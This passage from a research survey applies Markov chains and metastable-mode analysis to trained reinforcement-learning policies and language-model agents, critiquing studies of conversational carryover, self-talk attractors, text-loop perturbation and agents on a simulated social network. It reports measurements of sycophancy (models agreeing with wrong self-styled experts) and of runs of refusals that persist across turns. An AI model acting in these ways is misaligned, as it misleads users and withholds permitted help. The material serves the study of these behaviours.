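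Other researchers study trained agents with methods from animal research, as *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* suggests. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive in a large simulated landscape with food, water and predators. The agents first explored in widening loops, then mostly returned directly to food they had already found. A transition matrix based only on the agent's position and action would mix these two phases, so it would also need to include what the agent has already discovered.

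Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, reset the environment after each attempt at a maze or video game but left the network's memory intact. After a few attempts, the memory settled into a repeating loop. When they disturbed the memory or the environment, the agent soon returned to the same loop. Each behaviour had its own loop, though similar behaviours had loops of similar shape.

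Each loop could be a behavioural mode, though Li and colleagues looked for loops only in policies that had learned their tasks well. Their stability measure uses tiny disturbances, so it doesn't show how often a larger one would push the agent into a different loop.

### Abstract states for learning skills

PCCA+, which groups states using the leading eigenvectors, has been part of reinforcement learning since at least 2016. Lakshminaravanan, Kumar and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Option Discovery in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Spatio-Temporal Clustering*, use it to divide a task into abstract states, such as the rooms of a maze. The agent estimates from sampled trajectories what each action does, and PCCA+ gives every state $s$ a membership $\chi_j(s)$ in each abstract state $j$. To move towards abstract state $j$, the agent prefers actions that are expected to raise this membership.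 Roughly, the weight of action $a$ is

$$\max\left(\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\chi_j(s') - \chi_j(s),\; 0\right)$$

This gives the agent a skill, such as leaving a room through the door, which it can reuse in other tasks in the same environment.

The analysis describes the structure of the task, which can be very different from the modes of a finished policy. Two rooms joined by a narrow door are metastable sets for an agent that moves at random, because it rarely finds the door. A trained policy may go straight through, so the rooms aren't modes of its agent process. The same policy might get stuck in a loop in the middle of a room, which a map of the task would not show.

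A researcher could instead apply PCCA+ to the transition matrix of a finished policy. The formula would then show which actions bring the agent closer to a stuck mode. No published study appears to have done this.

### Koopman models with control

Redman (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Model Behavior via Koopman with Control*, fits linear models to the behaviour of trained policies in three standard tasks. These are balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The model has the form

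$$z_{t+1} = A z_t + B u_t$$

where $z_t$ contains the last few states and $u_t$ is the action. Redman trained 25 policies per task with each of two algorithms, PPO and A2C, and fitted a new model to 100 runs at regular points during training.

Redman's stability measure is the largest modulus of the eigenvalues of $A$. The controllability measure is the rank of the matrix $[B, AB, A^2B, \dots]$, which is the number of independent directions in which the actions can move the system. In the pole task, the reward of the A2C policies barely changed during the first 1,000 training epochs, but towards the end of this period the largest modulus fell and the rank rose. The reward started to increase only after these early signs of progress, and it was much higher by epoch 1,600.

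The meaning of the eigenvalues depends on the task. The best pole-balancing policies had a largest eigenvalue close to 1, as one would expect for steady balancing. In the pendulum task, the largest eigenvalue fell as the policies improved, because the agent has to swing the pendulum up instead of keeping it still.

The study reports only the largest eigenvalue and doesn't group states, so it doesn't identify behavioural modes. The matrix $A$ also leaves out the policy's reaction to the state. Suppose that $z_{t+1} = 1.1 z_t + u_t$ and the policy always chooses $u_t = -0.6 z_t$. The eigenvalue of $A$ is 1.1, which suggests that deviations grow. In the full agent process, $z_{t+1} = 0.5 z_t$, so deviations halve at every step. Finding modes would require analysing the process with the policy included.

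### Recognising known behaviour

In *Agent Behavioral Analysis Based on Absorbing Markov Chains*, Sartea, Farinelli and Murari (2019) classify agents by their behaviour, but only into classes known in advance. They build Markov chains from an agent's observed actions and compute, for each pair of states, the probability of ever reaching the second from the first. A classifier learns from labelled examples which probabilities correspond to which kind of agent.

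The agents in the game experiments follow hand-written strategies. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose whether to cooperate, the classifier distinguished six strategies with an F1 score of 0.94 (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). With nine strategies in a lottery game, it scored 0.96. Long-run probabilities were especially useful for classifying malicious software that hides among irrelevant actions. For one such family, they gave an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.44 for one-step probabilities.

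This method would fail for the four-state coding agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, so the probability that it eventually does is 1 for every pair of states, whether it takes 500 steps on average to escape its stuck mode or 50,000. Sartea and colleagues observed a similar problem in the prisoner's dilemma, where the classifier confused two strategies that differ only in how often they cooperate.

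### Cycles in learning

Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also look for attractors and cycles, but in the learning process. Each state is a set of the agents' parameters, and each step is a learning update. In the prisoner's dilemma, two learners mostly settled near mutual defection. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, the learners kept cycling. The policy such a cycle produces depends on when training stops, but the cycle doesn't show whether that policy, once fixed, has persistent modes of its own.

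### Can samples reveal an unknown mode?

Studies of finished policies make it plausible that recorded runs can reveal modes nobody has specified. Vieira and colleagues found an undesired attractor in a complicated robot, and Baram and colleagues extracted a readable transition graph from game play. These studies don't report escape times, while the walking and hopping studies report them only for a failure that the researchers had already defined. No study combines finding an unknown mode in sampled runs, estimating how long it lasts and checking that estimate on longer runs.

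Dash's grids would be a good place to try this. A researcher could keep the 5% exploration, record short runs, and build a Markov state model without looking at the full map. The same runs could test Jones-McCormick's classifier method, which nobody seems to have tried on trained policies. The exact transition matrix is easy to compute for 64 squares, so the researcher could check every mode and escape time against it and find any modes the short runs missed.

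## Evidence from language-model agents and conversations

Dash could list every state of a policy on a small grid, but a language model's transcript grows with every step, so it never returns to an earlier state. Researchers therefore label each turn or action and study the sequence of labels. They have done this for question-and-answer conversations, copies of a model talking to each other, a model that keeps extending its own text, and agents on a simulated social network. Some of the behaviour they found persists, but it is often unclear how long it lasts, or whether it comes from the agent or its input.

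### Does one refusal lead to another?

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, fitted two-state Markov chains to conversations, where the state is whether the model's latest answer shows a certain behaviour. They examined hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal and sycophancy. In the sycophancy tests, a user proposes an answer and asks whether the model agrees. The user is either right but full of self-doubt, in which case withholding agreement is sycophantic, or wrong but claiming expertise, in which case agreeing is sycophantic.

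The experiments used 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of six data sets and three open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each conversation stayed on one subject because similar questions were placed next to each other. A program labelled the answers by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and a manual check of 900 answers found about 6.5% of the labels wrong.

The table gives averages over the three models. The relaxation times follow from the published traces.

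| Behaviour and data set | Chance after a turn with it | Chance after a turn without it | Trace | Relaxation time (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 | 1.8 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy, user right | 55% | 23% | 1.33 | 0.9 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | 25% | 11% | 1.14 | 0.5 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 | 0.5 |
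| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 | 0.5 |

The *trace* is the sum of the transition matrix's diagonal entries, which here are the two chances of staying in the same state. It equals 1 if the previous turn makes no difference. In a two-state chain, the trace is $1 + \lambda_2$, where the second eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the difference between the two percentages in each row of the table. For SORRY-Bench, $\lambda_2$ is 90% minus 33%, or 0.57.

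An eigenvalue of 0.57 means that the effect of a refusal fades quickly. If one conversation has just had a refusal and another hasn't, the difference in their chances of a refusal shrinks to 6% of its original size after five turns. By contrast, the imbalance between the four-state coding agent's two modes lasts for hundreds of steps.

After a refusal, the chance of another is 90%, so a run of refusals lasts ten turns on average, half the conversation. Runs are this long partly because refusals are common in these data, which consist of requests that a model arguably should refuse. The fitted chain refuses 77% of the time in the long run. If each turn were independent, with that same chance of refusal, runs would still last 4.3 turns on average. Memory lengthens them by a factor of $1/(1-0.57)$, or 2.3.

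The same check matters for hallucinations. On Natural Questions, a wrong answer follows a wrong answer 74% of the time, but the chain gives wrong answers 70% of the time overall, so a previous mistake adds only about four percentage points. Simhi and colleagues read the 74% as a strong carryover effect, even though the trace of the transition matrix is close to 1, the value it would have if each answer were independent of the previous one.

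### The questions may explain much of the effect

Neighbouring questions were similar, so a model could refuse two in a row just because both asked for something harmful. The trace would then be well above 1 even if the model's earlier answers had no influence on its later ones. Pooling different tasks can create a false mode in a similar way.

Simhi and colleagues reran the conversations with the questions in random order, and the traces for refusal fell to 1.09 and 1.04. They conclude that earlier answers lose their influence when the conversation has no consistent topic. That is possible, but shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions, so this test can't separate the two explanations.

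A further test used only 200 questions, so that the same question came up in many conversations. It compared LLaMA-3.1's responses to the same question when the preceding turn had shown the behaviour and when it hadn't. The trace-like sums from this test imply the following effects of the preceding turn, in percentage points. The main results beside them are averages over three models, so the comparison is approximate.

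| Behaviour and data set | Main result | Same question |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user right | 33 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | 14 | 13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 13 | 3 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 12 | 3 |

Most of the apparent memory disappears for refusal, but less does for sycophancy, and almost none does in the case of the mistaken expert. This reverses the ranking in the main results, where refusal looked the most persistent of the three behaviours. However, these figures come from only one small model, and the paper gives no uncertainty for them.

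Another result supports this. In the main experiment, some questions appeared in several conversations. LLaMA-3.1 gave mixed responses, refusing in some conversations and answering in others, to only 10% of the repeated questions from SORRY-Bench and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer. For the others, the rest of the conversation didn't change the kind of response. With the self-doubting user, the share with mixed responses was 33%.

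Each conversation also opened with an example exchange. In the refusal tests, this example was a refusal, which could have raised the number of refusals, especially in the first few turns.

The previous turn had by far the largest effect. Turns two and three steps back had a small effect of their own, so the two-state chain is not exactly Markovian. If a third refusal is more likely after two in a row than after one, long runs will be more common than the chain predicts. A series of similar questions could also cause this, because two refusals in a row are better evidence of a harmful topic than one.

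GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed similar or weaker carryover. Their traces were between 0.99 and 1.14, except with the self-doubting user, where GPT-5's trace was 1.23 and Opus's was 1.40. The refusal tests are missing for both models because the companies' filters would have interfered.

### Does the geometry trap the model?

Simhi and colleagues also looked for the cause in the activations of the open models. They averaged the activations at the first token of each answer, separately for turns with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusal and between 6 and 14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and data set, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). They call this a geometric trap, in which the activations must rotate through a large angle before the behaviour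 can change.

The shuffled conversations are evidence against a trap. Putting the questions in random order hardly changed the angles. For LLaMA-3.1 on SORRY-Bench, the angle went from 67 to 69 degrees. But most of the persistence disappeared in the same conversations, so a large angle isn't enough to keep a model refusing. The angle more likely reflects how differently the model represents refusing and answering. The researchers say they haven't shown causation.

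### Copies of one model in conversation

In the previous experiments, someone other than the model chose every question. When two copies of a model talk to each other, each copy's output is the other's next input, so a small tendency can build up over many turns.

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to the summary in Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very little vocabulary. Anthropic calls the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

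The 90% figure shows that these conversations usually reach the state, but not how long they would stay in it. If a conversation enters the state with probability 0.05 per turn and never leaves, 90% of conversations are in it after 45 turns. The share is also 90% if conversations enter with probability 0.45 per turn and leave with probability 0.05, but each stay then lasts only 20 turns on average. Counting end points therefore can't distinguish a permanent trap from a state that conversations leave and soon re-enter. Telling them apart would require following the conversations further and counting how many leave.

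Ko and Geiping studied end points more systematically. They had two copies of the same model debate each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. They turned every response into a text embedding and subtracted the average for the topic, to remove differences due to the topic alone. Debates by different models began in a common region of the embedding space and drifted apart, each model towards its own region. When they repeated some of the debates three times, the debates reached similar regions. The pattern also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend.

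They measure how distinct the regions are with a separation score. Let $W_A$ be the average squared distance of model A's end points from their centre, $\mu_A$. The score is the average squared distance between A's end points and those of the nearest other model B, divided by $W_A$. The scores range from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and the paper takes values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance between two sets always splits into three parts, which gives

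$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

The score is therefore above 1 for any data with some spread in both sets, and two identical sets of end points would score exactly 2. Four of the eight models score below 2, but their regions may still be separate, since two wide clouds of points can lie side by side without mixing in a space of 384 dimensions. The score can't show whether the regions overlap, so the repeated runs and the plots are better evidence.

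Each model talking to itself is a separate process with its own transition probabilities. A region where GPT-4o mini ends up and another where Claude Haiku ends up therefore wouldn't be two behavioural modes of one process, in the sense of metastable sets, even if the regions were perfectly separate. Metastability would require at least two such regions for the same pair of speakers, with rare moves between them.

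Ko and Geiping mention one result that comes closer. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, a forum post from February 2026, Bricknell reports that a single model, DeepSeek-V3, has several distinct end clusters and that the opening conversation predicts which one it reaches. These clusters could be separate basins, or the conversations could simply be staying on the subject they started with. One could test this by starting many conversations from the same opening, checking whether they end in different clusters, and then continuing them to see whether they ever switch.

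A model's end point in a conversation depends on its partner. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the distance between their end points was on average 24% smaller than when each model talked to itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual region, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. An end region is therefore a property of the whole process, including the partner, just as a coding agent's modes depend on its harness. These debates started with the new partner from the first turn, so they don't show whether a model that has already settled in a region would leave it if its partner changed.

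### Pushing a text loop off course

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested whether a settled process can be dislodged. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps, adding up to 120 tokens per step. At step 15, Kaplanski inserted a passage from late in another run of the same kind. To track each run, Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters at each step and assigned the embedding to one of 12 clusters.

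Each disturbed run is paired with an undisturbed run that starts from the same text. Random sampling alone makes two undisturbed runs from the same start end in different clusters 35% of the time, about the rate expected if every run had a 78% chance of ending in one cluster and a 22% chance of ending in another. This rate is the baseline for measuring any effect of the inserted text. The table gives results for a loop that keeps only the last 12,000 characters, with 200 runs for each length of inserted text.

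| Inserted tokens | Ends in a different cluster from its twin | Changes cluster at once and is in the new cluster at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 4% |
| 80 | 58% | 4% |
| 200 | 62% | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 16% |

In the first column of results, about 50 tokens seem to be enough to redirect the loop. In the second, few runs moved straight to a new cluster and were still there at the end. Of the 200 runs with 400 inserted tokens, 69 changed cluster at once. By the end, 32 were in the new cluster, 13 were back in the old one and 24 were somewhere else. So 56 runs, or 28%, left the old cluster at once and were outside it at the end. The paper's abstract gives this figure as about 36%, which doesn't fit these counts, since only 34.5% of the runs changed cluster at the insertion.

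When the loop kept its whole history, runs more often departed and stayed away. The share that did so passed 50% at around 400 inserted tokens and levelled off at 75–80% from about 1,500. When a single passage was repeated to reach that length, 54–58% of runs stayed away, fewer than when several different passages were joined. Text on an unrelated subject had hardly any effect.

Kaplanski attributes the difference between the two kinds of memory to the trimmed loop soon dropping the inserted text. This doesn't fit the figures for 400 tokens. The inserted text is about 1,600 characters long and the model adds 600 to 700 characters per step, so after the remaining 14 steps the insertion is still among the last 12,000 characters. By then the loop has lost mainly its oldest text, and it isn't obvious why this should make departure less likely.

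If the model can still read the inserted passage, a lasting departure may be due to that passage rather than to a persistent mode. A better test of a persistent mode would delete the passage after a few steps and check whether the run stays where it is.

The results depend on how one draws the clusters and when one measures the runs. With 400 inserted tokens and trimmed memory, the share of runs that moved at once and ended in the same new cluster was 16% with 12 clusters, 10% with four, and 39.5% with a method that groups points by density. With 12 clusters but only the latest output embedded, it was 27%. With full history, the share fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, then rose to 41% at 3,000. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps and used the same clusters, the figures were 53%, 46% and 46%, so the dip at 2,000 tokens had mostly gone.

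How the loop updates its text matters even more. In other experiments, each output replaced the previous text, as in a harness that keeps only a running summary. Almost any inserted passage then redirected the loop, because it became the entire state. When the model could read the passage for one step but its own output became the next text, only 12–32% of runs changed cluster. A harness that keeps only a summary could therefore easily end a loop, or make any error that enters the summary persist.

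This is the most direct test of leaving a settled pattern among these studies of conversations and text loops. It measures how hard one has to push the process to make it leave, but doesn't estimate the escape time, which is how long the process takes to leave unaided. The two can be very different. A coding agent might rerun a failing command for 500 steps if left alone, but stop immediately when a user writes one sentence. To estimate an escape time, one would count how often undisturbed runs leave their cluster. The 35% baseline doesn't measure this because it compares two runs with each other, and they may have separated in the first few steps and stayed in their respective clusters afterwards.

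The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, and a partial repeat used GPT-4.1 nano. Both are small, older models from the same company. The loop also had no tools, no task and no way to detect a lack of progress.

### Loops in tool use

A tool-using agent that repeats failed calls is closer to the four-state example. Chen and colleagues found many such loops in Qwen3-8B, but the model's runs were too short to show how long a loop would last.

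A loop of 50 steps and one of 5,000 may be equally bad for a tester who only wants to know whether the agent succeeds within its step limit. The difference matters to a developer considering a higher limit, because more steps would let the first agent get out of its loop but would mostly make the second more expensive to run.

### Agents on a social platform

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* comes closest to a Markov model of freely acting language-model agents. Fifty agents, all running the same language model, could post on a public feed, send direct messages and join group chats. Each had a written personality and kept its own notes, and none had a task. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point, for about 65 hours each time.

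The researchers estimated a chain of actions from the agents' tool calls, and its most frequent transitions had similar probabilities in all ten worlds. This shows that the chain is reproducible, but not that it has the Markov property. A chain that omits something important about the agents' history would omit it in every world, so it could be just as reproducible. The researchers report no implied timescales at longer lags and no Chapman–Kolmogorov test.

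A second chain describes pairs of agents, hour by hour. Two agents are in contact during an hour if one writes to, mentions or reads the other. The chain separates brief contact from sustained contact, which begins with the seventh consecutive hour of contact.

| State of the pair | What happens in the next hour |
|---|---|
| brief contact | 56.5% fall silent, 4.2% reach sustained contact |
| sustained contact | 81.4% stay in contact |
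| silent after earlier contact | 1.4% resume contact |

Silence lasts much longer than sustained contact. A pair that has reached sustained contact remains in it for about 5 hours on average, while a silent pair takes about 71 hours to resume contact. That is longer than the 56 hours of data the researchers used, but they can still estimate it because every world has many silent pairs. A Markov state model can similarly estimate long timescales from many short runs.

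The longer a pair of agents has been in contact, the more likely it is to continue. A chain with a single contact state would not capture this, so it would predict too few long relationships. Splitting the state at seven hours only partly fixes the problem. Moving the boundary from four hours to ten raised the chance of staying in sustained contact from 76% to 84%, so that chance still depends somewhat on how long the pair has already been in contact.

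This pattern may arise because contact strengthens itself, for example when agents write notes about each other. Or some pairs may suit each other from the beginning, so that the pairs still talking after seven hours are mostly the well-matched ones. The repeated worlds give some support to the second explanation. Twenty-three pairs formed sustained relationships in at least four of the ten worlds, when about 12 would be expected from how sociable each agent is. But with another model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair did so in four or more of ten worlds. The agents' habits also vary between models. Agents based on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept up sustained contact with 39 of the 49 others on average, compared with about three in the main experiment.

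### An agent that stopped acting

A smaller experiment in the same paper produced behaviour that looks more like a persistent mode of a single agent. The researchers added an agent with an authoritarian personality to one world, and by the end it had fallen silent. When they restarted the world from its final state and ran it for another 24 hours, the agent took 46 turns and wrote down its thoughts, but never read, posted or sent anything.

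They then restarted the same world, changing only another agent's notes and conversation history, which they replaced with the silent agent's. This agent kept its own personality. It had taken 49 actions in 24 hours with its own history, but it took none in 45 turns with the silent agent's, and its written thoughts resembled those of the silent agent. In the opposite exchange, the authoritarian agent received the active agent's history and took four actions.

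The silence came mainly from the accumulated history rather than the personality prompt. It didn't come from the network's weights, because all these agents share them. For a developer, this suggests clearing or editing an agent's memory before rewriting its instructions. The history can't be the whole explanation, though, because the authoritarian agent was much less active than the other agent with the same history.

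This is in effect a restart from inside a mode, and it gives a lower bound on the mean escape time. If the agents left the silent mode with a constant probability per turn, 91 turns without an action would put the mean escape time above about 30 turns, with 95% confidence. The true figure could be 100 turns or 10,000. The experiment covers one pair of agents and a single run of each exchange. An agent without a task may also have good reason to stay silent.

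The pooled chain of actions would probably not reveal this mode. An agent that wakes up, finds nothing new and ends its turn produces the same record of actions as one that has stopped responding to anything. To separate the two, the state would have to include how long the agent has been inactive, or whether it has unanswered messages.
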